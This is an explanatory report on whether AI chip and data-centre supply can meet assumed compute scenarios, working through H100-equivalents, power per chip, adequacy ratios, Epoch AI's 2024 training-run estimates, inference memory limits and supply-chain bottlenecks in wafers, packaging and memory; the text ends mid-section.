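# Whether AI chip and data-centre supply can meet assumed compute scenarios: how the answer depends on planning assumptions

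## What does it mean to say that chip and data-centre supply is enough?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots run on specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Supply is enough if industry can make, house and power the chips needed for a given use of AI by a given date. Governments, AI companies and researchers try to work out whether supply will be enough, and their answers differ widely, often because they assume different dates, growth rates and quantities. Military planners have long had the same difficulty judging whether munitions supply is enough.

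Compute usually means the computing work that AI needs, or the capacity to do it. A compute scenario is an assumed amount of compute for a stated purpose by a stated date. The purpose may be training, in which a developer builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through it, or inference, which is running the finished model for users.

### From silicon wafer to data centre

Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others. Most of these firms have no chip factories and send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Nearly all the world's supply of AI chips passes through TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC makes the processor part of the chip on logic wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across. One wafer yields about 28 processors for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip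 that is still the standard for comparison. Printing the finest circuits requires a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

AI processors need very fast memory beside them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is the most expensive component of the chip. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, then joins the memory and processor in one unit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that a logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Every step is necessary, so output can grow only as fast as the slowest steps allow. In 2025, those were memory and packaging.

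Server makers mount the finished chips in racks with ordinary processors and network equipment. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a conventional data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, and chillers or cooling towers outside release the heat. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators as backup. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Stargate Abilene, a Texas site for the AI company OpenAI. It will need about as much electricity as Seattle, cost $32 billion for buildings and equipment, and take around two years to build.

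### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. Analysts give the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, where each number takes up eight binary digits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip part of the work but that most uses of AI cannot exploit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database therefore halves it, to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 16-bit precision the H100 runs at half that speed, so readers can misjudge a chip's speed by a factor of two if the precision isn't given.

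Chips differ greatly in speed, so their supply can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed at 8-bit precision. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most public totals, warns that this measure is a proxy based on paper specifications. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that over a year to 2026 the world's compute grew 2.6 times by this measure, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. A count of H100-equivalents would therefore have understated supply growth for a scenario about agents.

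Data-centre size is measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, of power capacity. Average consumption is usually 60–80% of capacity. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI multiplied this by 1.96 to account for the rest of the server and network equipment, and by 1.2 for cooling and power distribution, which gives roughly 1.7 kilowatts per chip. One gigawatt therefore supports nearly 600,000 H100s.

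Newer chips do more work per watt, so the computing capacity of a gigawatt rises over time. OpenAI had 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to 386,000 and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about 640,000 per gigawatt at the end of 2024 and 900,000 a year later. Sources also measure gigawatts differently. Some count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, but the whole site needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much at peak.

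### Output, installed base and stockpile

Output, the installed base and stockpiles are easy to confuse. Output is the chips made in a year, the installed base is all the chips already in service, and a stockpile is chips, parts or materials that someone holds for later use.

By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but not all of them were running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the installed base at about 16 million if the delay is one quarter and about 12 million if it is two. Nobody outside the industry knows which delay is right, and assuming two quarters instead of one lowers the starting point of any supply calculation by 25%.

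The same source estimates that the total tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of the world's compute at the end of that year was less than a year old. At that rate, retirements hardly matter (Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals), and today's total is a poor guide to the total in three years.

Stockpiles are smaller and harder to see. In January 2026 Nvidia held inventories worth $21.4 billion at cost, most of it for AI chips. About $3.8 billion was raw material, probably mostly memory, and half-finished and finished products made up $8.8 billion each. Epoch AI assumes that most of the finished and nearly finished goods ship within about a quarter, which makes them working inventory more than a reserve. One exception is the stock of about 700,000 H200 chips that Reuters reported Nvidia had at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once export approval came. Chips that buyers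 have received but not yet switched on are already included in a count of chips sold, but must be added once to a count of chips in service.

### The adequacy ratio

These quantities fit into one fraction:

adequacy ratio = (chips in service + new output by the date + stock drawn down) × share available for the purpose ÷ amount needed

Supply is adequate at 1 or above. The share is there because no single purpose gets all the world's chips.

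In an invented example with round numbers, 20 million H100-equivalents are in service and 5 million are in stock. Factories will make 25 million in the coming year and 50 million in the year after. The purpose in question requires 20 million.

| Case | Chips counted | Share | Available | Ratio | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due in one year | 20 + 25 + 5 = 50 | 25% | 12.5 | 0.63 | No |
| Due in two years | 20 + 75 + 5 = 100 | 25% | 25 | 1.25 | Yes |
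| Due in one year, larger share | 20 + 25 + 5 = 50 | 50% | 25 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Due in two years, first year's output lost | 20 + 50 + 5 = 75 | 25% | 18.75 | 0.94 | No |

The factories are the same in the first three rows, so an analyst who reports "not enough" from the first row and one who reports "enough" from the second do not disagree about any fact.

It often helps to find an assumption's break-even value, the value at which the answer changes. Here the break-even share is 40% if the chips are due in one year and 20% if they are due in two. A reader who is unsure of the right share may still be sure that it is below 40%, which settles the one-year case.

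Chips also need data centres with enough power to run them, so the same fraction can be calculated in gigawatts. The lower of the two ratios determines whether supply is enough. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power for the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents need about 22 GW. If only 15 GW were available, the ratio for power would be 0.68, and any chips beyond what 15 GW could run would sit in warehouses.

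Using a single share for the whole bracket is a simplification, because a company that rents its computers may have contracts for much of next year's output and almost no claim on the chips already in service.

### Forecasts, feasibility studies and stress tests

Supply estimates come from different kinds of studies, and "enough" means something different in each. A forecast estimates what will happen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes a conditional forecast that, if past growth continues, the leading machine of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW.

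A feasibility study estimates what could happen if someone chose to pay for it. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times larger than the one used to train GPT-4 (2023), would probably be possible. The study did not assess whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI estimated that in 2030 a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power, and that one developer could gather 2 to 45 GW across many sites, with a best guess of 8 GW.

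A single campus could supply at most 0.6 times the power that the projected 9 GW machine needs. The best guess for many sites together is 0.9 times, but the full range runs from 0.2 to 5, which is too wide to show much about whether supply is enough. The multi-site figures assume that the work can be divided among distant sites, which the study thought technically feasible.

The two kinds are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Epoch AI had no direct way to observe how fast power supply could grow, so it used utilities' and analysts' projections of how fast it would grow, and noted that this made its figure "arguably conservative". If a feasibility study built this way finds that supply is insufficient, the reason may only be that nobody has planned the expansion yet.

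A stress test removes part of a supply estimate, such as a factory, a supplier or a trade route, for a set period. The last row of the table is a small stress test. TSMC's plants are obvious candidates for removal because almost all leading AI chips depend on them. Huawei's chips, about 6% of the 2025 total, come from a largely separate supply chain. Even a good forecast cannot show the effect of such a loss if it assumes that nothing goes wrong.

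### The planning assumptions

A planning assumption is a value that the analyst chooses before calculating. Seven of them do most of the work.

- Purpose. One record training run, a developer's whole research programme and a public service for a billion users need different amounts of compute, and some need different kinds of chip.
- Date. It fixes how much new output counts, and whether power stations and buildings that take years to complete count at all.
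- Growth of output. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that the number of chips made would rise by 30% to 100% a year and that chips would become 44% faster each year. Together that is growth in compute of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. The observed rate since 2024 is about 2.5, inside the range, but over four years the low end multiplies yearly output by 12 and the high end by nearly 70.
- Share. The same study supposed that the best-placed company might put 26% of AI data-centre capacity into one training run. At the end of 2025 OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had 11–15% of the chips in service, and about half of its compute in 2025 went to inference. That leaves 5–7% for all its research and training. The 26% was meant for 2030 and for a company that concentrates its machines on a single run, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a fourfold gap in the share is a fourfold gap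 in the ratio.
- Length of use. A 5 GW campus in 2030 could complete about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days or 2 × 10²⁹ in a little over 300, by Epoch AI's reckoning. Developers already use this freedom: Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute.
- Stocks. The analyst has to decide which inventories exist, who controls them, and whether half-finished chips can be completed if a supplier drops out.
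- Interruption. Most studies set this to zero, often without mentioning it. Any other value needs a cause, a start and a duration, and a view on how quickly output recovers.

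## How is a compute scenario turned into a number of chips and gigawatts?

Analysts first need an amount of compute to apply the planning assumptions to. They can arrive at this amount in several ways, each with its own assumptions that are hard to see in the final number. They then use a short formula to convert the compute into a number of chips, and a few engineering figures to convert the chips into gigawatts.

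### Where the target comes from

The simplest method is to extend a trend. Its fullest defence is in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. The analyst measures past growth, studies its causes, and assumes that it will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle. This method depends on the causes of the growth lasting. Training compute has grown largely because of spending on training runs, which grew about 2.5 times a year up to 2024. Small errors in the growth rate also compound. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. Over six years, growth of 4 times a year multiplies the compute used in a training run by about 4,100, and growth of 6 times a year multiplies it by about 47,000.

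Other analysts start from spending and divide a budget by the expected price of compute. In 2024 Epoch AI assumed that an H100 cost about $30,000 and that leading chips would become 44% faster and 10% more expensive each year. On those figures, an H100-equivalent would cost about $6,000 in 2030. A budget of $100 billion, the reported size of a project that Microsoft and OpenAI were then planning, would buy about 17 million of them, compared with 3.3 million at the 2024 price. But if buyers with large budgets want more chips than factories can make, sellers can charge more and the same money buys fewer chips. An analyst who starts from spending is therefore partly assuming the adequate supply that they want to test.

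Adding up announced projects ties the estimate to specific owners and sites, but it assumes that the owners will finish on time and that nobody will announce anything more. Developers eventually withdraw most of the power projects waiting for a connection to the US grid. At the time of Epoch AI's 2024 study, these projects totalled 1,480 GW, more than the 1,200 GW of all existing US plants. New projects can also appear quickly. In 2022, the utility Georgia Power reported that new data centres and factories had raised its electricity needs to 17 times what it had forecast 18 months earlier. Lists of projects are therefore most useful for the next two or three years.

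A "what if" calculation starts from a target the analyst simply chooses, such as a training run of a given size or every software engineer in the world using AI heavily. It estimates the chips and power the target would need, but not whether anyone will want it or pay for it. In practice, analysts combine methods. In 2024, for example, Epoch AI used a trend to choose its target for 2030, then treated that target as a "what if".

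### Epoch AI's calculation of 2024

That calculation is a good example to follow because Epoch AI published every step. It starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, compute grows about 5,000-fold in six years, so a run on trend in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

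The formula for a training run is:

FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run obtains. It is well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s for 72 days at 16-bit precision, at which each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips could have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, and the run obtained a little under 40% of that.

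For 2030 Epoch AI assumed 40% utilisation, 8-bit precision (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) and a run of six months:

chips = 2 × 10²⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 16 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI rounded this to "almost 20M" and assumed that a single developer could get at most about 20% of the world's chips, which put the world total at close to 100 million. Without the rounding, the total would be 80 million.

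The figure of 100 million chips can be misread. Epoch AI described it as manufacturing capacity, but a developer trains on the chips it already has as well as those made this year. If output grows 2.5 times a year and no chips are retired, the installed base is about 1.7 times the latest year's output, so factories need to make only 60 million chips in the final year to bring the installed base to 100 million. The study also gives 100 million as an estimate of supply, meaning the chips one developer could devote to training rather than the world total.

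For power, Epoch AI went back to Llama 3.1. Its 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts of capacity, counting cooling and other equipment. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 GW if nothing else changed, more than three times the capacity of all US data centres at the time. Epoch AI expected three gains to reduce this:

- Hardware. The work that chips do per watt had improved by about 28% a year, which gives a factor of 4 by 2030.
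- Number format. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit precision gives a factor of 2.
- Duration. Training runs had been getting about 20% longer each year, which gives a factor of 3 and would stretch Llama's 72 days to about seven months.

Together, longer runs, the change of format and better hardware cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. The requirement would be 17 GW without longer runs, 11 GW without the change of format, and 22 GW without better hardware. Epoch AI thought one developer could gather 8 GW across many sites, and staying within that requires a combined gain of about 17. If runs became only twice as long, the gain would be 16, which is just short.

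Starting from the chip count gives nearly the same figure. Sixteen million H100s at 1.7 kilowatts each would draw 27 GW, or about 7 GW with hardware that is four times as efficient. Only the hardware gain applies here, because the chip formula already includes the number format and the longer run. Dividing by the full efficiency factor of 24 would count those two gains twice and give about 1 GW. This mistake is easy to make when an analyst takes the chip count from one source and the efficiency factor from another.

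### What later work changed

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* has a higher target. It puts the growth of training compute at 4 to 5 times a year and expects the largest models of 2030 to take about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models in 2025. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is the starting point, the 2030 run takes 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two and a half times the 2024 target, and needs about 40 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation for six months. Grok 4's run was about ten times larger than the largest runs known in mid-2024, so within about a year the trend was ahead of the 2024 projection.

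The newer report also compares the run with the world's installed base of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of installed capacity, and that this capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year. Training runs could therefore grow faster than installed capacity for a while, though how long depends on the exact rates. If the compute used in a run grew 4-fold a year, one run would occupy 40% of the world's chips after five years. At 5-fold a year, it would need 121%. If runs also became 20% longer each year, these figures would fall to 16% and 49%. Capacity has since grown somewhat faster, 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the figures with longer runs would be 9% and 26%.

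Trends in training compute and chip supply can each look reasonable alone but conflict within a few years. The conflict appears only when the analyst calculates the share of chip supply that training would use.

The assumed share has changed less than the actual share. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that Google had owned the most AI chips of any company at the beginning of that year, with between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. Its best guess for Google's share was a third. It then assumed that four-fifths of Google's chips would be available for training, which gives the 26% already mentioned.

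The four-fifths figure assumes that developers find it worthwhile to use about as much compute running a model as training it. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a developer uses one unit running last year's model for every four it uses training the next, so training takes 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. This share is not very sensitive to the growth rate, since growth of 2.5 times a year would still give 71%. It is much more sensitive to the assumption that people use only last year's model and that running it takes about as much compute as training it did.

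The evidence since then suggests a smaller share for training. *AI in 2030* keeps the premise that a model's lifetime use is comparable to its training, but OpenAI's actual split in 2025 was about even. If training gets 50% of a developer's chips instead of 80%, the best-placed developer has 17% of the world's chips for its run instead of 26%. The world then needs about 97 million H100-equivalents instead of 61 million for the same 16-million-chip run. The research firm 451 Research projects that inference will rise from 34% of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 to 46% in 2030, according to WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026). WEKA sells storage for inference, and the figure covers organisations of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about the few developers that train the largest models.

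A leading developer's share of all chips may rise, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's installed compute tripled in 2025. A developer that kept growing this much faster than the world total would increase its share by about a third each year.

### How far two assumptions move the result

Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that training runs would last two to nine months and that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the existing supply. The table applies the formula to those ranges for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and 30-day months. The power figures are for hardware four times as efficient as the H100.

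| Length of run | Chips for the run | Power | World total at 10% share | At 20% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 million | 20 GW | 480 million | 240 million | 120 million |
| 6 months | 16 million | 7 GW | 160 million | 80 million | 40 million |
| 9 months | 11 million | 4.5 GW | 107 million | 54 million | 27 million |

The world total ranges from 27 million to 480 million H100-equivalents. This 18-fold difference comes from varying two assumptions, with the training run kept the same size in every cell.

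World capacity had reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The lowest total in the table is 1.6 times that and the highest is 28 times. With capacity growing 2.5 times a year, the world would reach the lowest in about six months and the highest in a little over three and a half years.

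Training for longer requires fewer chips, but it delays the model's release and commits the chips to a model design that may be out of date by the end. Epoch AI thought runs of more than a year unlikely for that reason. A developer has much less control over its share of the chip supply, which depends on what its competitors buy.

### Chips for running models

If using a model over its lifetime takes as much compute as training it, then a model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and used for a year needs about 8 million H100-equivalents for inference, at 40% utilisation. This is a reasonable first estimate, but the formula is less reliable for inference than for training, because a chip's memory speed often matters more than its processor speed.

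This is because of how a chatbot produces an answer. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips first process all of the user's input at once, which is mostly calculation. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they have to read the entire model from high-bandwidth memory, along with the KV cache, which stores notes on everything in the conversation so far.

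Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has a worked example. It uses Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model takes up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one reading takes about 0.87 thousandths of a second. For a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, reading memory takes about 869 milliseconds plus 0.5 for each user served at the same time. Calculation takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. The rack can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time:

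time = the larger of (1.5 × users) and (869 + 0.5 × users) milliseconds

Below about 870 users, memory speed is the limit and a faster processor would not help, while above that number the processor is the limit.

Real systems fall short of such figures. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model and found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated processing speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed, so memory is the limit more often. After correcting for this, it estimated that at the end of 2025 the world's 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips (the GB300 is a later version) could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion for 25,000, and 500 million for 128,000.

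Epoch AI estimated what demand would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. It assumed 30 million engineers worldwide, 47% of them daily users, and 1 million to 25 million output tokens a day for each daily user. That comes to roughly 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The next table converts the upper figure into chips and power, using the average output per rack from Epoch AI's estimate and 100 kilowatts per rack, which is on the low side.

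| Input per request | Output per rack, tokens a second | Racks for 4 billion a second | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 417,000 | 9,600 | 0.7 million | 1 GW |
| 25,000 tokens | 125,000 | 32,000 | 2.3 million | 3 GW |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,400 | 384,000 | 28 million | 38 GW |

The number of answers is the same in each row, but the number of racks required varies 40-fold with the length of the input. The estimated 48,000 racks give an adequacy ratio of 5 for short requests, 1.5 for medium ones and 0.13 for long ones. At the lower demand figure, even long requests have a ratio of 2.5. These figures assume that use is spread evenly over the day, so real systems would need more racks to cover busy hours.

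Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity for a given model grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, while two rough measures of demand, the tokens that Google processes and a worldwide total from the newsletter Exponential View, grew by a factor of about 10 a year. If both rates continued, a capacity-to-demand ratio of 5 would fall to 1 in about a year and a half. Epoch AI stressed the uncertainty about demand. Much of the growth in tokens may come from smaller and cheaper models. Demand also depends on price, and a rise from current prices would push some users to smaller models and lead others to use less.

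### The Inference Performance Index

Long inputs are typical of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and reread their earlier work at each one. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that in August 2026 agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from stored prompts, which need little calculation but take up memory. OpenRouter is a single platform and had to guess which customers were agents.

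A count of H100-equivalents ignores memory, so Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) describes the index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as processing speed. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request in the standard test has 262,000 tokens already stored and about 1,000 new ones to process.

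The 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), against 2.6-fold growth in H100-equivalents, comes from this index. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. Most of the gap between the two figures is due to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only half of its peak processing speed, and that one GB300 counts as eight H200s. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.

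Suppose that in mid-2025 there were just enough chips for the agents then in use, and that the need grew fourfold over the following year. Measured by processing speed, the older unit, the adequacy ratio in mid-2026 is 2.6 ÷ 4, or 0.65, which is a shortage. Measured by the index, the same chips give a ratio of 4.6 ÷ 4, or 1.15, which is enough. If the need had grown tenfold, like the measures of total token demand, supply would have fallen short by either unit, with ratios of 0.26 and 0.46. The choice of unit changes the conclusion only when the need grows by a factor of between 2.6 and 4.6.

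When Epoch AI tested the index on a newer model, Kimi K3, GB300 chips delivered only about half the calculated output. If all chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth figure is unchanged. If only Blackwell chips do, growth was still at least 2.9 times, but much closer to the growth in processing speed. Even if the 4.6 figure is right, analysts can't safely extend it as a trend. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's next generation improves on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, whereas the GB300 improved on the H200 by a factor of 8.

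No single index fits every use. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that the ratio of calculation to memory that agents need varies substantially, for example between a chatbot and an agent that operates a computer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays the work of real coding agents on a system and reports how many agents the system can serve per megawatt. This measure doesn't require counting chips, which is useful when power is the scarce input.

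The same problem affects comparisons between countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI compute as China in 2026. The estimate depends on whether the analyst measures Blackwell chips' performance at 8-bit or 4-bit precision.

### Testing several assumptions together

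The usual way to test a calculation is to change one assumption at a time and leave the others at their best guess. For Epoch AI's training run, the best guesses are six months and a 20% share, which give a world total of 80 million H100-equivalents. Changing only the duration gives 54 million to 240 million, and changing only the share gives 40 million to 160 million. If the world will have 250 million, supply is adequate in all of these tests. Yet a developer with a 10% share that wants to finish in two months needs a world total of 480 million, so the ratio of supply to requirement is 0.52. One-at-a-time tests miss this case because the assumptions multiply each other and the tests never change two together.

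Combining the worst values of everything has the opposite fault. Epoch AI meant its ranges as 80% intervals, with a 10% chance that the true value lies below and 10% that it lies above. If duration and share are independent, the chance that both are at or beyond their unfavourable ends is only 1%. To get an 80% range for the result, an analyst can combine the two ranges on a logarithmic scale. Assuming roughly bell-shaped uncertainty on that scale, the widths add like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

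√((ln 4.5)² + (ln 4)²) ≈ 2.05, and e^2.05 ≈ 7.7

The ranges for duration and share span factors of 4.5 and 4. The 80% range for the world total is therefore about 8-fold, which is wider than either assumption gives alone but much narrower than the 18-fold range from multiplying the two factors.

This range assumes that a developer's share of chips and the length of its training run are independent, but they may not be. A developer with a small share has a reason to train for longer, which offsets some of the shortage. With a moderate correlation of 0.5 between small shares and long runs, the range narrows to about 4-fold. Fierce competition could instead spread chips among many developers and make each of them hurry. With a correlation of 0.5 between small shares and short runs, the range widens to about 12-fold.

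Epoch AI's own model accounted for some of these links. It repeatedly sampled all the inputs from probability distributions and correlated some of them. Faster growth in chip output tended to come with faster growth in data-centre power, on the reasoning that large investments in one would bring investment in the other. Slower improvement in chips tended to come with longer training runs. Epoch AI lists no correlation between training duration and a developer's share. It set the strengths of the correlations by judgement, and no data set exists from which to measure them.

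Such links also matter because a scenario needs chips and power at the same time. If chips and power each have a 70% chance of being adequate, the chance that both are is 49% if the two are independent and 70% if they always succeed or fail together.

Some steps in the conversion are simple arithmetic, such as adjusting for the length of a training run. A nine-month run that ends in December 2030 must start at the beginning of April, while a two-month run can start in November. If the installed base grows 2.5 times a year, it will be 1.7 times larger in November than in April. The nine-month run needs 4.5 times fewer chips for the same compute, but the share of the installed base it needs is only about 2.6 times smaller.

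When nobody can justify probabilities for the inputs, break-even values are more useful than ranges. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation requires that the installed base (in millions of H100-equivalents) × the developer's share × the length of the run in months be at least 96. The table gives the smallest sufficient share.

| Installed base | 2-month run | 6-month run | 9-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
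| 25 million | impossible | 64% | 43% |
| 50 million | 96% | 32% | 21% |
| 100 million | 48% | 16% | 11% |
| 200 million | 24% | 8% | 5% |

With the 5–7% share of installed chips that OpenAI had for research and training at the end of 2025, even a nine-month run would need an installed base of roughly 150 to 210 million chips. With a 40% share, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same run would need 27 million. For the later target of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, every share in the table is two and a half times larger, and a two-month run would need more than 100 million chips.

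## Which part of the chip supply chain sets the limit?

Whether the installed base reaches 50 million or 200 million H100-equivalents by a given date depends on how many chips factories can finish. Whichever of logic wafers, memory and packaging runs out first limits output. In two detailed supply forecasts from 2024 and 2025, analysts expected packaging and memory to be the limit and wafers to be plentiful. That held for 2025, but wafers also ran short in 2026.

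### Converting wafers, memory and packaging into chips

The number of chips in a year is the smallest of:

- logic wafers × chips per wafer × yield
- packaging wafers × chips per packaging wafer × yield
- memory supplied ÷ memory per chip

Yield is the fraction of units that work. A failed packaging step usually ruins the processor and memory already attached, so low packaging yield also raises demand for processors and memory.

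In an invented example, 500,000 logic wafers yield 12 working chips each, enough for 6 million chips. Packaging lines can handle 4 million, and there is memory for 4.8 million. Packaging therefore limits output to 4 million, and doubling the number of logic wafers adds nothing. Expanding packaging by half raises output by only 20%, because memory then runs out.

The conversion also depends on how much memory each chip has. Epoch AI puts the price of HBM at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. At $15, the $35 billion of HBM sold in 2025 comes to about 2.3 billion gigabytes. That would equip 29 million H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 17 million H200s with 141.

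Manufacturers publish few of these quantities, so analysts infer them. TSMC reports its revenue by node, a generation of manufacturing process such as 3-nanometre, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, 3-nanometre revenue of $8.01 billion at $20,000 a wafer implies about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide given TSMC's share of roughly 90%. The research firm SemiAnalysis separately estimated 385,000 for TSMC, so the method looks accurate to within about 10%.

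Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's estimated market share, then checks the result against yearly totals published by the memory maker Micron. Its packaging estimate is the weakest because TSMC doesn't disclose its capacity. Epoch AI instead takes analysts' year-end figures and draws straight lines between them. Those figures are 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000–110,000 expected at the end of 2026.

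### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI based its 2024 range for growth in chip output, 30% to 100% a year, largely on forecasts by chip companies. TSMC had forecast that AI server demand would rise 50% a year. Epoch AI treated this as revenue growth, subtracted expected price rises and estimated that the number of chips would grow about 35% a year. The same adjustment to a forecast by AMD gave 60%. The top of the range matched the fastest recent expansion of packaging.

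Epoch AI did not expect wafer supply to be the limit, because the 2 million H100s projected for 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. It assumed that world production of 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month would grow 5% to 20% a year. That gave 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030, of which about 20% would go to AI chips. After allowing for faster chips and for the share that one developer could devote to training, Epoch AI's median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range of 20 to 400 million.

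It also estimated an upper bound of about a tenfold gain if TSMC gave AI all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below. Going from 20% of wafers to all of them would multiply output by five. The tenfold estimate is loose, because the two ranges Epoch AI published differ by a factor of 10 at the bottom and 4 at the top. A gain that large would also require packaging and memory to keep up.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated chip supply for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. He expected the total chip area produced to grow 1.65 times a year and computing speed per unit of area to grow 1.35 times, so the total computing power produced would grow about 2.2 times a year. He based the 1.65 on packaging and memory capacity, which he expected to double every year. He then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and use taller memory stacks.

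Dean thought wafers were "very unlikely" to be the limit before 2028. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre production in 2023, and even if their production doubled every year, they would need no more than about 40% in 2027. After that, he expected wafers to slow the growth in chip output to about 1.25 times a year. He forecast that the world's stock of AI chips would be 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

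### How the forecasts have done

Dean's totals can be checked against a running total of Epoch AI's central estimates of how many chips of each model were sold each quarter. The two cover similar sets of chips. Dean counts chips from any maker that are at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, while Epoch AI covers the largest designers, which account for the large majority of the world's compute. Dean weights operations by their precision and Epoch AI compares 8-bit operations, but the results are about the same for most chips.

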